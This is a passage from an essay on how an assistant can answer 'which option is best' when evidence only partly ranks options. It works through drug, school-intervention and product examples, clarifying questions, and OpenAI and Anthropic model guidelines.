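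|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.9 | R |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | Q |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.9 | P |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.3 | P |

R is best when *w* is below 1/3, Q when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and P when it is above 2/3, with ties at the boundaries. P therefore suits someone who values a point of benefit more than twice as much as a point of tolerability, and R suits someone who values a point of tolerability more than twice as much as a point of benefit.

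T never comes first, even though no single option dominates it. It beats Q only when *w* is above 3/4 and beats P only when *w* is below 5/8, so at least one of them is always ahead. This happens because a blend of three parts Q to one part P would average 7.5 on benefit and 6 on tolerability, which is better than T. The blend's weighted score always falls between those of P and Q, so whichever of them scores higher also beats T.

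But a patient can't take the average of two drugs. Suppose someone needs a benefit of at least 7.3 to work and can't cope with tolerability below 5. P fails on tolerability, and Q, R and S fail on benefit. Only T meets both minimums. A weighted sum can't represent this person's needs because it lets a high score on one measure make up for any shortfall on the other.

An assistant that kept only the options that rank first under some weighting would discard T, the only drug this patient could use. Dominance is a safer reason to drop an option, because a drug that beats S on both measures also meets any minimums that S meets.

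### How a composite score hides the weights

Product reviews and league tables often combine several measures into one composite score. This produces a full ranking only because someone has chosen the weights, which readers may not know.

Equal weights are also a choice, and their effect depends on the scales. If a reviewer scored tolerability out of 20 instead of 10 and added it to benefit, each original point of tolerability would count twice. This is the same as setting *w* to 1/3, so Q would lose the one-point lead it has over R at equal weights and the two would tie.

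The formula for combining scores can also change which option ranks first. *Spie charts for quantifying treatment effectiveness and safety in multiple outcome network meta-analysis* (Daly, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2020) proposes a chart with one slice per outcome. The slice's angle represents the outcome's weight and its radius represents the treatment's score, so its area depends on the square of the score. Squaring favours options with one very high score. For the five drugs, squaring the scores would shrink the range in which Q is best from a third of all possible weights to a ninth, between 4/9 and 5/9.

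Daly and colleagues designed this chart to replace the radar chart, which has a worse flaw. A radar chart marks each score on a spoke and joins the marks, so the area of the resulting shape depends on which outcomes are next to each other. In one example, they score dietary oils and fats on four blood lipids. Safflower oil covers a larger area than corn oil (0.72 against 0.67) when total cholesterol is opposite HDL, or "good", cholesterol, but a smaller area (0.64 against 0.66) when total cholesterol is opposite LDL cholesterol. They also found that putting benefits and harms in the same chart concealed important differences in safety, and they recommend a separate chart for each.

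Chiocchia, Furukawa and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and visualising the trade-off between benefits and harms*, combine the two areas but make the trade-off explicit. Their formula is

net benefit = benefit area − λ × harm area

They vary λ (lambda) from 0, which ignores harm, to 1. They describe the result as a way to explore trade-offs and warn against using it as a ranking measure.

They applied the method to 18 antidepressants. After consulting clinicians, they gave remission more weight than response (0.7 against 0.3), and dropout because of side effects more weight than dropout for any reason (also 0.7 against 0.3). Vortioxetine, bupropion and escitalopram were the best options at every value of λ. The table gives the estimated percentage of patients with each outcome for those three drugs and agomelatine.

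| Drug | Response | Remission | Dropout for any reason | Dropout because of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vortioxetine | 68.2 | 41.3 | 17.6 | 6.2 |
| Bupropion | 64.5 | 45.9 | 24.9 | 9.5 |
| Escitalopram | 63.8 | 39.3 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| Agomelatine | 61.3 | 36.2 | 20.8 | 5.4 |

On these estimates, vortioxetine dominates escitalopram and 14 other drugs, so escitalopram's place in the top three is no reason to choose it over vortioxetine. No drug dominates agomelatine, but it never ranks higher than fifth on the composite. Its only advantage over vortioxetine is that its rate of dropout due to side effects is 0.8 percentage points lower. For a patient who considers that difference too small to matter, vortioxetine is better than agomelatine, and only vortioxetine and bupropion remain as options.

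The order of bupropion and vortioxetine depends on the weights for response and remission. With the clinicians' weights, bupropion has a slightly higher net benefit at every λ from 0 to 1. If response and remission count equally, vortioxetine has the higher net benefit at every λ.

The range of λ is also narrower than it looks. Squaring makes small probabilities much smaller, so harm can count for much less than benefit even at λ = 1, which appears to weight them equally. For vortioxetine, the benefit area is 0.259 and the harm area is 0.012. A top three that stays the same up to λ = 1 may change for a patient who would give up a lot of benefit to avoid side effects.

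### Using a range of weights

Many people who can't give an exact weight for benefit, such as 0.62, can still say that it matters more to them than tolerability, and few can be more precise. This restricts *w* to values above 1/2, which is enough to rule out R as the best drug. P and Q are then *possibly best*, because each comes first for at least one weight in the range. An option is *necessarily best* if it comes first for every weight in the range. If the user's weight were between 0.4 and 0.6, Q would be necessarily best, and the assistant wouldn't need the exact figure.

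Dominance ranks only two of the ten pairs of drugs, but a range of weights can rank more. When *w* is above 1/2, the weighted sum ranks six pairs, because P, Q and T each beat R and S at every weight in that range. That leaves trade-offs between R and S, and among P, Q and T.

Robust ordinal regression is a family of methods for inferring the range of weights from a few of the user's choices. Suppose a user would choose Q over P, and T over R. With a weighted sum, the first choice means that *w* is below 2/3, and the second means that it is above 7/16. Q has the highest total at every weight in between, so it is necessarily best. The user compared only four of the drugs, in two pairs, and didn't have to name a weight.

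That conclusion depends on using a weighted sum. Robust ordinal regression usually allows more flexible scoring rules, in which an extra point can be worth more in one part of the scale than in another. If moving from 7 to 7.5 on benefit makes a large difference to this user, T could be best without contradicting either choice, so Q would be only possibly best. An assistant needs to consider minimums and thresholds as well as weights before it calls an option best "whatever your priorities".

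Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis draws many sets of weights at random and counts how often each option comes first. If every value of *w* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, P, Q and R each come first a third of the time, and S and T never do. If the user says that benefit matters more, P comes first two thirds of the time and Q one third.

An assistant shouldn't tell this user that P is twice as likely to be the right choice, because the shares assume that a weight of 0.95 is as likely as one of 0.55. If most people who say that benefit matters more mean only slightly more, Q is the better choice for most of them. The weight at which the order changes, 2/3, doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is the more useful result.

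### Which school interventions dominate which

The Teaching and Learning Toolkit from the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity in England, covers more than 30 ways to improve pupils' attainment. For each one, it lists the average effect in extra months of progress, the cost and the strength of the evidence. The table uses the foundation's pages on *Metacognition and self-regulation*, *Peer tutoring*, *One to one tuition*, *Small group tuition* (2023) and *Reducing class size*. The figures for feedback come from the foundation's *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2023).

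| Intervention | Extra months | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and self-regulation | 8 | very low | extensive |
| Peer tutoring | 6 | very low | extensive |
| Feedback | 6 | very low | moderate |
| One to one tuition | 5 | moderate | moderate |
| Small group tuition | 4 | low | moderate |
| Reducing class size | 1 | very high | very limited |

These six interventions can be almost fully ranked. Metacognition and self-regulation, which means teaching pupils to plan, monitor and evaluate their own learning, dominates the other five. Peer tutoring dominates the remaining four, and feedback dominates the three after that. Smaller classes come last on all three measures. The only trade-off among the 15 pairs is between one to one tuition and small group tuition.

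If a head teacher asks whether to spend money on smaller classes or on tuition to raise attainment, an assistant that answers "it depends on your priorities" would therefore be withholding a ranking it could give. The foundation's estimate for smaller classes is 2 months in the 2023 guide and 1 month on the newer page, but smaller classes rank last on either figure.

The choice between one to one and small group tuition depends on budget. The Toolkit's "low" cost band goes up to £200 per pupil per year and its "moderate" band up to £720. At the top of each band, £18,000 would pay for one to one tuition for 25 pupils or small group tuition for 90. Based on the average effects, one to one tuition would add 125 months of progress in total, and small group tuition would add 360. Small groups are the better use of a fixed budget if many pupils need help. If only five pupils need help and the school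 can afford either, one to one tuition offers each of them one more month of progress than small group tuition.

That extra month is uncertain. The Education Endowment Foundation converts effect sizes, a standard measure of the difference between two groups, into whole months. Five months covers effect sizes from 0.36 to 0.44 and four months covers 0.27 to 0.35, so the real gap could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.17 before allowing for any error in the estimates. Studies that directly compare one to one tuition with small groups have mixed results, and in some, groups of two or three did as well or better. The foundation suggests that schools may want to try small groups first because they cost less. That is sensible advice when the difference in cost is fairly clear and the evidence may not settle which option works better.

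Cost bands can also hide a trade-off. In 2020–21, schools paid about £167 to £180 per pupil for 15 hours of one to one tuition subsidised by a government tutoring programme. At that price, one to one tuition would move into the low cost band and appear to dominate small group tuition, with more progress, the same cost band and equally strong evidence. But small group tuition would presumably still have cost less per pupil because pupils share a tutor, so schools would still have had to weigh the extra progress against the extra cost.

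The order also depends on the question. The Toolkit measures attainment, so a school that wants smaller classes to reduce teachers' workload is using a measure that the table leaves out. A school may also want to help a few struggling pupils more than to raise the average. One to one tuition is designed for that, and low-attaining pupils are particularly likely to benefit from it, so metacognition's higher average doesn't settle the matter. (A school could, of course, do both.)

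Averages can also hide differences between subjects and between school levels. One to one tuition adds about six months of progress in literacy but only two in mathematics, and it works better in primary schools than in secondary schools. An assistant advising a mathematics department should compare the mathematics figures for one to one and small group tuition, rather than setting the two-month figure against the four-month average for small groups across all subjects.

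Some of the dominance in the table is less secure than it looks. Peer tutoring and feedback both add six months at very low cost, so only the strength of the evidence separates them. In the 2023 guide, peer tutoring added five months, one fewer than feedback. The foundation has since begun updating the Toolkit with new methods. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Teaching and Learning Toolkit* explainer, the first ten topics to change included metacognition and peer tutoring but not feedback or either kind of tuition. The table may therefore mix figures from the old and new methods. France (2026), in *The Education Endowment Foundation Toolkit*, criticises how the Toolkit combines research reviews, using its treatment of behavioural interventions as the example.

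Strength of evidence is also better used to judge how far an estimated effect could be wrong than as a separate measure in a test of dominance. Pupils gain nothing from the number of studies about an intervention. If strength of evidence counts as a separate measure, a thoroughly studied intervention with a tiny effect can remain unbeaten because no other intervention has better evidence.

### When the scores are uncertain

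Chance can make one option appear to dominate another. If two options are equally good on every measure and the errors on each measure are independent, one will appear to dominate the other half the time when there are two measures, and one time in eight when there are four. Chance can also hide dominance, because a single unlucky result can make an option that is better on every measure look like part of a trade-off. In the cancer example, chemoradiotherapy followed by chemotherapy fails to dominate chemotherapy followed by radiotherapy only because it scores 72 against 76 on distant control.

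To test in practice whether one option dominates another, an assistant can use the same intervals and worthwhile differences as in the single-measure case. The evidence should rule out a disadvantage large enough to matter on every measure and show an advantage on at least one.

Even after a user has explained their priorities, the evidence can also be too uncertain to show which of two options is better for them. Suppose the difference between drugs P and Q has a standard error of one point on each measure, and the errors are independent. P leads by two points on benefit and Q by four on tolerability, so the evidence shows which drug is better on each measure. If a user puts a weight of 0.8 on benefit, P's total is 7.8 and Q's is 7, but the 95% margin for the difference is about 1.6, so the evidence doesn't show which drug is better for this user. The same is true for any weight on benefit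 between about 0.43 and 0.99.

For those users, stating a weight turns a trade-off pair into an unresolved one. Asking for a more exact weight wouldn't help much, but better data would.

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis can draw both the scores and the weights at random, but a single percentage then mixes uncertainty about the two. If Q comes first in 60% of the draws, it might be clearly best for 60% of the sets of weights, or it might have a 60% chance of being best whatever the weights. The user's priorities would settle the choice only in the first case. Calculating Q's chance of being best separately for several sets of weights shows which case applies.

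Mavridis, Porcher and colleagues (2019) extend the P-score to several outcomes in *Extensions of the probabilistic ranking metrics of competing treatments in network meta-analysis*. For each treatment, they calculate the probability that it is better than each rival on every outcome, then average these probabilities. They tested the method on 212 trials of 15 antipsychotic drugs and placebo. On reducing symptoms and keeping patients on treatment, amisulpride scored 87%, clozapine 85% and olanzapine 81%. When they added weight gain, amisulpride fell to 56%, clozapine to 14% and olanzapine to 3%. These scores depend partly on the correlations between outcomes, which the researchers assumed for the illustration.

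Despite its 14%, clozapine may be the best drug for a patient who cares most about symptoms, because it had the highest score for reducing them. The extended score counts only the rivals that a treatment beats on every measure. If the scores for drugs P to T were exact, Q and T would each get 25% for dominating one rival out of four, and P, R and S would all get zero. But P is best for anyone with a weight above 2/3, while S is best for nobody. To decide which options to drop, an assistant needs to know the probability that an option has a rival that is better on every measure.

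Being unbeaten is also weak grounds for recommending an option. Placebo is unbeaten on the three separate P-scores because no drug does as well on weight gain, but it comes last on the other two outcomes. Mavridis and colleagues handle this trade-off by asking how much extra weight gain a patient would accept for better symptom control. Amisulpride ranks high even if the patient would accept none, and clozapine and olanzapine score higher as the acceptable amount increases.

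## Choosing between one pick, a shortlist, a conditional answer and a question

Once an assistant knows which options are unbeaten, it can name one, offer a shortlist, say which option suits which priority, or ask the user a question first. The best response depends on why the evidence doesn't rank these options against each other.

### Matching the answer to the reason

The assistant should first rule out any option that the evidence shows is worse than another, whatever form the rest of the answer takes. A shopper choosing among four vacuum cleaners benefits from knowing that A beats C and D, even if nobody knows whether A or B is better. If only one option remains, the assistant should name it. If several remain, the next step depends on why they are unranked.

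| Situation | What to answer |
|---|---|
| One option beats the rest | Name it. |
| Tie | Name the cheaper or more convenient option. If those are level too, pick either and say that the pick is arbitrary. |
| Unresolved pair | Give both as a shortlist, with a default and the reason for it. |
| Trade-off pair | Say which priority leads to which option. |
| Incomparable options | Describe what each offers and leave the choice to the user. |

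If two machines run equally long and one costs less, the cheaper one is the better choice for anyone who cares only about run time and price. The assistant has to pick arbitrarily only when the machines also tie on everything else the user cares about. Telling the user that the pick is arbitrary is useful, because they can then stop comparing.

When the evidence doesn't show which of two options is better, the assistant still needs a default, because the user may have to buy something before better data arrive. In the laboratory test of four products, D is ruled out after correction for multiple comparisons, but none of A, B and C is shown to be better than another. If B costs much less than A, B is a sensible default. If they cost the same, A is the sensible default because it has the highest score so far. A long track record is another good reason to make a product the default, since it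 makes unexpected problems less likely. Popularity is a weaker reason, because people may have bought the product on an assistant's advice.

Reversibility can matter more than any of these. In Cochrane's example of heavy menstrual bleeding, hysterectomy probably leaves the fewest patients dissatisfied, but the trials don't clearly show that it does better than the Mirena coil. A patient who tries the coil first can have it removed and still choose a hysterectomy later, whereas a hysterectomy is permanent. The coil is therefore a reasonable default, although someone who dreads another failed treatment might still prefer surgery.

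When the options involve a trade-off, the assistant can often give one sentence instead of a table of weights. For example, it can recommend drug P to anyone who values benefit more than twice as much as tolerability, drug R to anyone with the opposite priorities, and drug Q to everyone else. It should also mention drug T for patients who can't tolerate P and need more benefit than Q gives.

The evidence may rank some options on a shortlist while the choice between others depends on what the user values. Suppose two migraine drugs are equal in everything except price, and a third prevents fewer attacks but has milder side effects. The assistant can recommend the cheaper of the first two, unless the patient would accept more attacks in exchange for milder side effects. If it just called all three "good options", the patient wouldn't learn that two of them differ only in price or that the third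 involves a trade-off.

### When a clarifying question is worth asking

We can use the same drugs to calculate the value of asking a question. P scores 9 on benefit and 3 on tolerability, Q scores 7 on both, and R scores 3 on benefit and 9 on tolerability. If every weight on benefit between 0 and 1 is equally likely, an assistant that always names Q averages 7, while one that always names P or always names R averages 6.

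If the assistant asks about priorities first, the third of users with a weight below 1/3 get R, which averages 8 for them. The third with a weight above 2/3 get P, which also averages 8. The rest get Q, which scores 7. The overall average is (8 + 7 + 8) / 3, or about 7.67, so asking gains about 0.67 points.

| What the assistant does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always names P, or always names R | 6.00 |
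| Picks P, Q or R at random | 6.33 |
| Always names Q | 7.00 |
| Asks which measure matters more, then names P or R | 7.50 |
| Asks whether either measure matters more than twice as much as the other | 7.67 |

The last question does better because it divides users at 1/3 and 2/3, the weights at which the best drug changes. It achieves the full gain without requiring users to give an exact weight.

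Asking is worthwhile only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If about 9% of users gave up at the question and took no drug (a score of 0), asking would do no better than naming Q at once. Unreliable replies also reduce the benefit. If a third of users misjudged their priorities and were equally likely to put themselves in either wrong group, the average would fall back to 7.

What the user has already said can make a question less valuable. If the user has said that benefit matters more, and every weight on benefit above 1/2 is equally likely, the best guess changes from Q to P. P averages 7.5 for such users, and a further question adds only 0.17 points. Before asking, an assistant can work out what it would recommend after each likely reply, and it shouldn't ask if the recommendation would always be the same.

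A conditional answer can often achieve the same gain as a question without making the user wait. Users who are told which priorities P, Q and R each suit can choose a drug for themselves, and if they all choose correctly, they also average 7.67. A question works better when the conditions would fill a page, as they might for thirty laptops that differ on eight measures.

It is also better to ask when a wrong guess could do serious harm. Suppose one user in fifty has a medical condition that makes Q dangerous, and taking Q would leave that person 100 points worse off than taking the best safe drug. Asking about the condition gains an average of two points per user, three times the gain from asking about priorities, even though most users will answer "no" and get the same recommendation as before.

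None of this helps when the evidence doesn't show which of two products is better, because the user doesn't know either. The assistant should search for more evidence instead.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, similarly tells a model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking a question. The model should first try to fill gaps from context or trusted sources. It should then attempt an answer and tell the user what information would improve it, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

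In OpenAI's examples, a model asked about popular colleges in Rochester should assume the user means Rochester, New York, which is probably right, and mention that it can cover a different Rochester. A guess about which Giants' roster a user wants could easily be wrong, so the model should ask which of three sports teams they mean, unless its memory shows that they support one of them. OpenAI encourages clarifying questions only in live conversation. When a program will read the output, the model should go ahead despite some ambiguity, so it needs a sensible default.

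The 2025 edition also puts five outcomes in order, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

When a test doesn't rank A against B, "The test doesn't show whether A or B is better" is a confident right answer about the evidence. Mistaking it for no answer would place it below a lucky guess in this order.

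The order also doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, which an assistant needs to know to decide when to guess. Suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. With two options, the assistant's best guess is right at least half the time, so on average it never loses points by guessing, or by sounding confident. If a confident wrong answer loses 8 points instead of 2, a confident answer scores higher on average than a hedged one only when the assistant is more than 87.5% sure. In the laboratory test, it can be 99% sure that A is better than C but only 83% sure that A is better than B, so it should state the first claim confidently and hedge the second.

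As a rule of thumb, OpenAI tells the model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence the user's behaviour. Of the comparisons missing for the four vacuum cleaners, only the one between A and B meets that condition, so an assistant can mention that gap and leave out the others.

OpenAI has since revised the rulebook several times. Its *Model Release Notes* list an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance is relevant to "which is best?" when the evidence supports no single best option. On 29 October 2026, the company announced a reorganisation of the rulebook around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

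The new edition points the same way on most of these matters:

- **Taking sides.** The model can take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.
- **Uncertainty.** Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).
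- **Context.** A new subsection covers how past conversations and memories should inform the model's view of a user's preferences. An assistant that remembers a user's priorities may not need to ask about them, but it should mention that it is relying on them in case they have changed.
- **The user's own choice.** OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes. The model can raise overlooked consequences, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

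The last of these rules out naming P based on an unstated guess that the patient cares most about benefit, but the assistant could still name P and state that assumption. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who compared the two editions, found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Anthropic's guidance for Claude covers both errors. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith reject help of a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind and ask Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. They also discourage deliberately vague answers and ask for calibration, meaning that stated confidence should match the strength of the evidence. An assistant that follows this advice would plainly state any ranking the evidence supports, and would tell users about a trade-off instead of settling it for them. It would not answer "Both have their strengths" when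 one option wins on every measure. If there is a trade-off, it could answer "Choose P if preventing attacks matters most", which is conditional but not vague.

### Are OpenAI's model answers fair or evasive?

Rules like these are easiest to judge by their examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and that the model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. Two examples from the 2025 edition are harder.

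In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. In the answer OpenAI approves, the assistant explains that adopting can save a life and often costs less, but that a shelter dog's history and temperament may be less predictable. A reputable breeder charges more but offers a dog with known traits and health history. The assistant then suggests adoption for someone who wants to give a home to a dog in need, and a breeder for someone with specific needs, such as a service dog.

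This is a fair conditional answer. It ranks the options on each measure and shows which option suits which priority, so a reader can use it to decide. OpenAI's example of a bad answer lists three arguments for adoption and none for breeders. OpenAI objects that the moralising tone might alienate people with valid reasons to use a breeder. A more serious fault is that the answer leaves out the measures on which a breeder does better, so adoption appears better on every measure.

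The approved answer could still go further. It doesn't rule out any option, even puppy mills, which put profit before animal welfare and are a poor choice for almost anyone who cares about a dog's health. It ends by offering more information about either route, but asking whether the user needs a particular breed or a predictable temperament would do more to settle the choice. The user may also be asking which option is morally better, not just which is better for their household. The answer treats the welfare of shelter dogs only as one of the user's possible motives, so it leaves the moral question unanswered.

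In the other example, the question is whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. According to the approved answer, higher taxes can raise significant revenue but may reduce investment or drive wealth abroad, so the decision involves balancing revenue, economic impact and society's values.

That comes closer to a dodge. The assistant can reasonably leave the final verdict to the user, because people disagree about fairness and no study can settle how to weigh it against growth. But there may be evidence on how much money a particular tax raises and how many people move to avoid it. The answer gives no amounts, doesn't distinguish between kinds of tax, and doesn't include the priorities that would favour an increase. An assistant could compare specific proposals, rule out any that raise less money and do more economic damage than another without being fairer, and leave the user to weigh the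 rest. OpenAI's own guidance supports this, since it calls for attention in proportion to the evidence and for avoiding false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view.

### Should an assistant always name one option?

There is a good case for always naming one option. The user asked for one, and a shortlist leaves them with part of the work they wanted to avoid. The time spent comparing two kettles can easily be worth more than the difference between them. The user also has to end up with something, so if the assistant refuses to pick, the user still has to. If the pick is unsuitable, the user can say so and get another.

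The last argument is weaker than it looks, because people can correct a pick only if they know what was wrong with it. A patient who is told "take P" may put up with its side effects for years without learning that Q exists. Some choices, such as having an operation, also can't be reversed the way a shopper can return a kettle. And people may take a bare pick to mean that the evidence ranks all the options when it ranks only some.

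When the evidence doesn't show which option is better, an assistant shouldn't claim that one is, but it can still recommend one for another reason. For example, it could say, "The tests can't separate A and B, so I'd get B, which is £30 cheaper." This gives the user one product to buy, and a user who doesn't care about £30 can ignore the recommendation. In most everyday cases, an answer like this can satisfy both people who want a single pick and people who don't want the assistant to go beyond the evidence.

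The assistant can also recommend a default when the options involve a trade-off, if it has a good reason for that default. When it knows nothing about the user's priorities, Q is a better default than P or R because Q is never more than two points behind the best drug, whereas P and R can each be six points behind. The assistant can therefore recommend Q and say when P or R would be better.

A default is harder to justify when the question is mainly about how much weight to give each consideration, as with the wealth tax or the choice between law and music. By naming an option, the assistant would supply the values that the user was trying to work out. If a user asks outright which side the assistant would take, OpenAI's current rules allow it to answer. It should then say which values led to its answer, so that someone with different values can discount it.

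### Picking and choosing

*Picking and Choosing* (Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, 1977) distinguishes *choosing* an option because you prefer it from *picking* one when you want one of the options but have no reason to prefer any of them. A shopper who takes one of many identical cans of soup is picking.

An assistant can properly pick arbitrarily when options tie on everything the user cares about. When there is a trade-off, each option has reasons in its favor, and how much they matter depends on the user. If the assistant names one option without finding out what matters to the user or stating an assumption, it makes a choice on the user's behalf, even if the result may look like a harmless pick. Two options that the evidence doesn't rank fall between a tie and a trade-off. One may well be better, but if there is no evidence about which, and they don't differ in cost or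 risk, the assistant can only pick arbitrarily.

The opposite mistake is to present an arbitrary pick as a reasoned choice. An assistant that picks one of two tied vacuum cleaners and then praises its "superior build quality" has invented a reason and implied a ranking that the evidence doesn't support.

OpenAI's 2025 edition includes an example of open picking. A user insists that the model must take a side in a debate or the user will be punished, and the approved reply announces the result of an imaginary coin flip. The reply's main merit is that it is honest about being arbitrary. But the two sides of a debate are rarely tied, and a coin flip ignores any reasons for preferring one of them. It is better suited to choosing between equivalent options, such as two identical kettles.

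### When millions of people get the same pick

An assistant that breaks a tie between products the same way for a million people can reshape a market, whereas one shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup affects almost nobody else.

Suppose A and B tie, and the assistant always names A. No buyer gets a worse machine, but the maker of B loses the half a million sales it would have made if buyers had split evenly. If B then leaves the market, A's maker can raise its price. A also collects more reviews, which may make it look like the safer default next time. Where capacity is limited, users are also worse off. If an assistant sends everyone to one of two equally good clinics, the queue soon makes that clinic the worse choice.

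When the evidence doesn't show which of two products is better, the main danger is that an assistant steers everyone to the worse one. Suppose one product is four points better, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If the assistant recommends the same product to everyone, there is a 50% chance that every user loses four points. If it splits users evenly between the two, half of them will lose four points. The expected loss is two points per user either way, but splitting prevents the case where everyone loses and lets people compare results.

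These are good reasons to randomise when options are tied, or when they are unresolved and nothing favours either as a default. The assistant should use a random number generator, because a model may favour one name even when instructed to pick at random. It could instead name both options and let the user pick, but should randomise their order in case people tend to take the first.

When the options aren't equally good, randomising does worse on average than always naming the best one. Picking among P, Q and R at random averages 6.33, compared with 7 for always naming Q. Products A and B score 82 and 80, so splitting users evenly between them would lose an estimated one point per user compared with always naming A. Recommending different options to different users might still be worthwhile if people could learn from the results, but deliberately assigning patients to different drugs to compare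 the results is a medical trial, and the patients would need to consent.

Sometimes people benefit from getting the same answer. Different picks would cause problems for colleagues who need compatible software, or for a family buying tools that share a battery. Someone who asks the same question twice may also lose trust in an assistant that changes its answer without explanation. The assistant can avoid these problems by randomising once per user or group and keeping the result. Remembering earlier picks also helps prevent the losing sequence of career changes that Chang describes.

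Companies may be tempted to break ties in favour of whoever pays them. A single user loses nothing if two products really are tied and cost the same, but a company that earns commission this way has a reason to find more ties. It could do so by raising the smallest worthwhile difference or by leaving out a measure on which its partner's product does badly. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue. Such a promise is easier to check if ties are broken at random, because an outside tester should then see tied products come up equally often over many conversations.

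## Wording the answer, and what readers take from it

An assistant can identify the unbeaten options correctly and still mislead people with a phrase such as "the top choice" or "it depends". Each of the three sample answers below appears beside an overclaiming version and an evasive one. Bold type marks the words that distinguish the versions.

### Three questions, each answered three ways

A shopper asks which of the four laboratory-tested products is best.

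| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Fits the evidence | "Skip D, because **the other three all beat it**. The test **isn't precise enough to show which of A, B and C is best**. If they cost the same, I'd get A, **which has the highest score so far**. If B is much cheaper, I'd get B." |
| Overclaims | "**A is the best**, followed by B, C and D." |
| Evades | "All four are solid products, and the right one **depends on your needs**." |

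The first two answers both point the shopper towards A. The first also gives the reason, so a shopper who finds B at half the price knows that buying it is reasonable. The second states an order for all six pairs, although only the three pairs that include D differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The evasive answer prompts the shopper to think about their needs, although the problem is a lack of data.

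A parent asks which treatment does most to shorten a child's acute diarrhoea.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Fits the evidence | "Zinc combined with either the yeast *S. boulardii* or the clay smectite **is among the most effective** treatments. The trials **don't show which combination works better**. The probiotic *L. rhamnosus* GG with smectite **may be** among the most effective too, but **the evidence for it is very uncertain**." |
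| Overclaims | "*L. rhamnosus* GG with smectite **works best**. It shortens diarrhoea by 51 hours." |
| Evades | "Several treatments **may help**, but **every child is different**, so ask your doctor." |

The overclaiming version quotes a real estimate but leaves out how weak the evidence for it is. In the evasive version, "may help" understates the evidence, because moderate-certainty evidence shows that both zinc combinations work. With any of these answers, an assistant should also tell the parent when to see a doctor, but that advice doesn't replace the ranking.

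A head teacher asks whether to pay for smaller classes, one to one tuition or small group tuition to raise attainment.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Fits the evidence | "**Don't pay for smaller classes**, because both kinds of tuition add more progress on average and cost less. Choose small groups **if many pupils need help**. Choose one to one tuition **if only a few do and you can afford it**, though it isn't certain to work better." |
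| Overclaims | "**One to one tuition is the best option**, because it adds five months of progress." |
| Evades | "Each approach **has its strengths**, and the best choice **depends on your school's priorities**." |

The first and last of these answers both make the choice conditional. But a head teacher can count the pupils who need help and use the first answer to choose an option, whereas "your school's priorities" doesn't point to any particular option. The evasive last answer also makes smaller classes a possible choice again.

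The accurate answers are the longest, but each takes fewer than 60 words.

### Words for ties, unresolved pairs and trade-offs

The wording should let a reader see whether to stop comparing, look for better evidence or think about their own priorities.

| Kind of pair | Clear wording | Wording that blurs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | "There's no difference worth paying for." | "There's no significant difference." |
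| Unresolved, no comparison | "Nobody has tested them against each other yet." | "They're about the same." |
| Unresolved, weak comparison | "The test was too small to show which is better." | "There's not much in it." |
| Trade-off | "P is better if you care most about preventing attacks, and R if you care most about avoiding side effects." | "They're both good options." |

"No significant difference" is probably the most misleading wording, because researchers may use it for either a tie or an unresolved pair. Standard medical phrasing distinguishes the two. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* lists "results in little to no difference" as a suggested phrase for a treatment when high-certainty evidence shows that any effect is unimportant. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives the GRADE wording for very low certainty, which is that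 the effects are "very uncertain".

"Nobody has tested them against each other" also has to be true. In the diarrhoea review, most pairs of treatments had only indirect evidence, which ranked one treatment above the other for some pairs but not for others. For a pair it didn't rank, an assistant could say, "No trial has compared them directly, and the indirect evidence doesn't show which is better."

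Some pairs need two of these wordings at once. Drugs P and Q are a trade-off pair, but noisy scores can make it unclear which is better even for a user who mostly values benefit. An assistant could tell that user, "P seems to suit you slightly better, but the trials are too small to be sure," rather than "It depends on your priorities."

### What "among the most effective" means

Under the GRADE guidance from Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, reviewers write that treatments "are among the most effective" when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate, and that they "may be among the most effective" when it is low or very low. The verb shows how good the evidence is, while "among the most effective" shows which group a treatment falls into. The word "among" is useful for a partial ranking because it leaves the order inside the group open.

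Someone new to GRADE's wording could easily read "this may be one of the best" as it might be meant in ordinary speech, that the treatment worked a little less well than the others. In GRADE, "may be" doesn't describe the size of the effect, and *L. rhamnosus* GG with smectite gets "may be" despite having the largest estimate.

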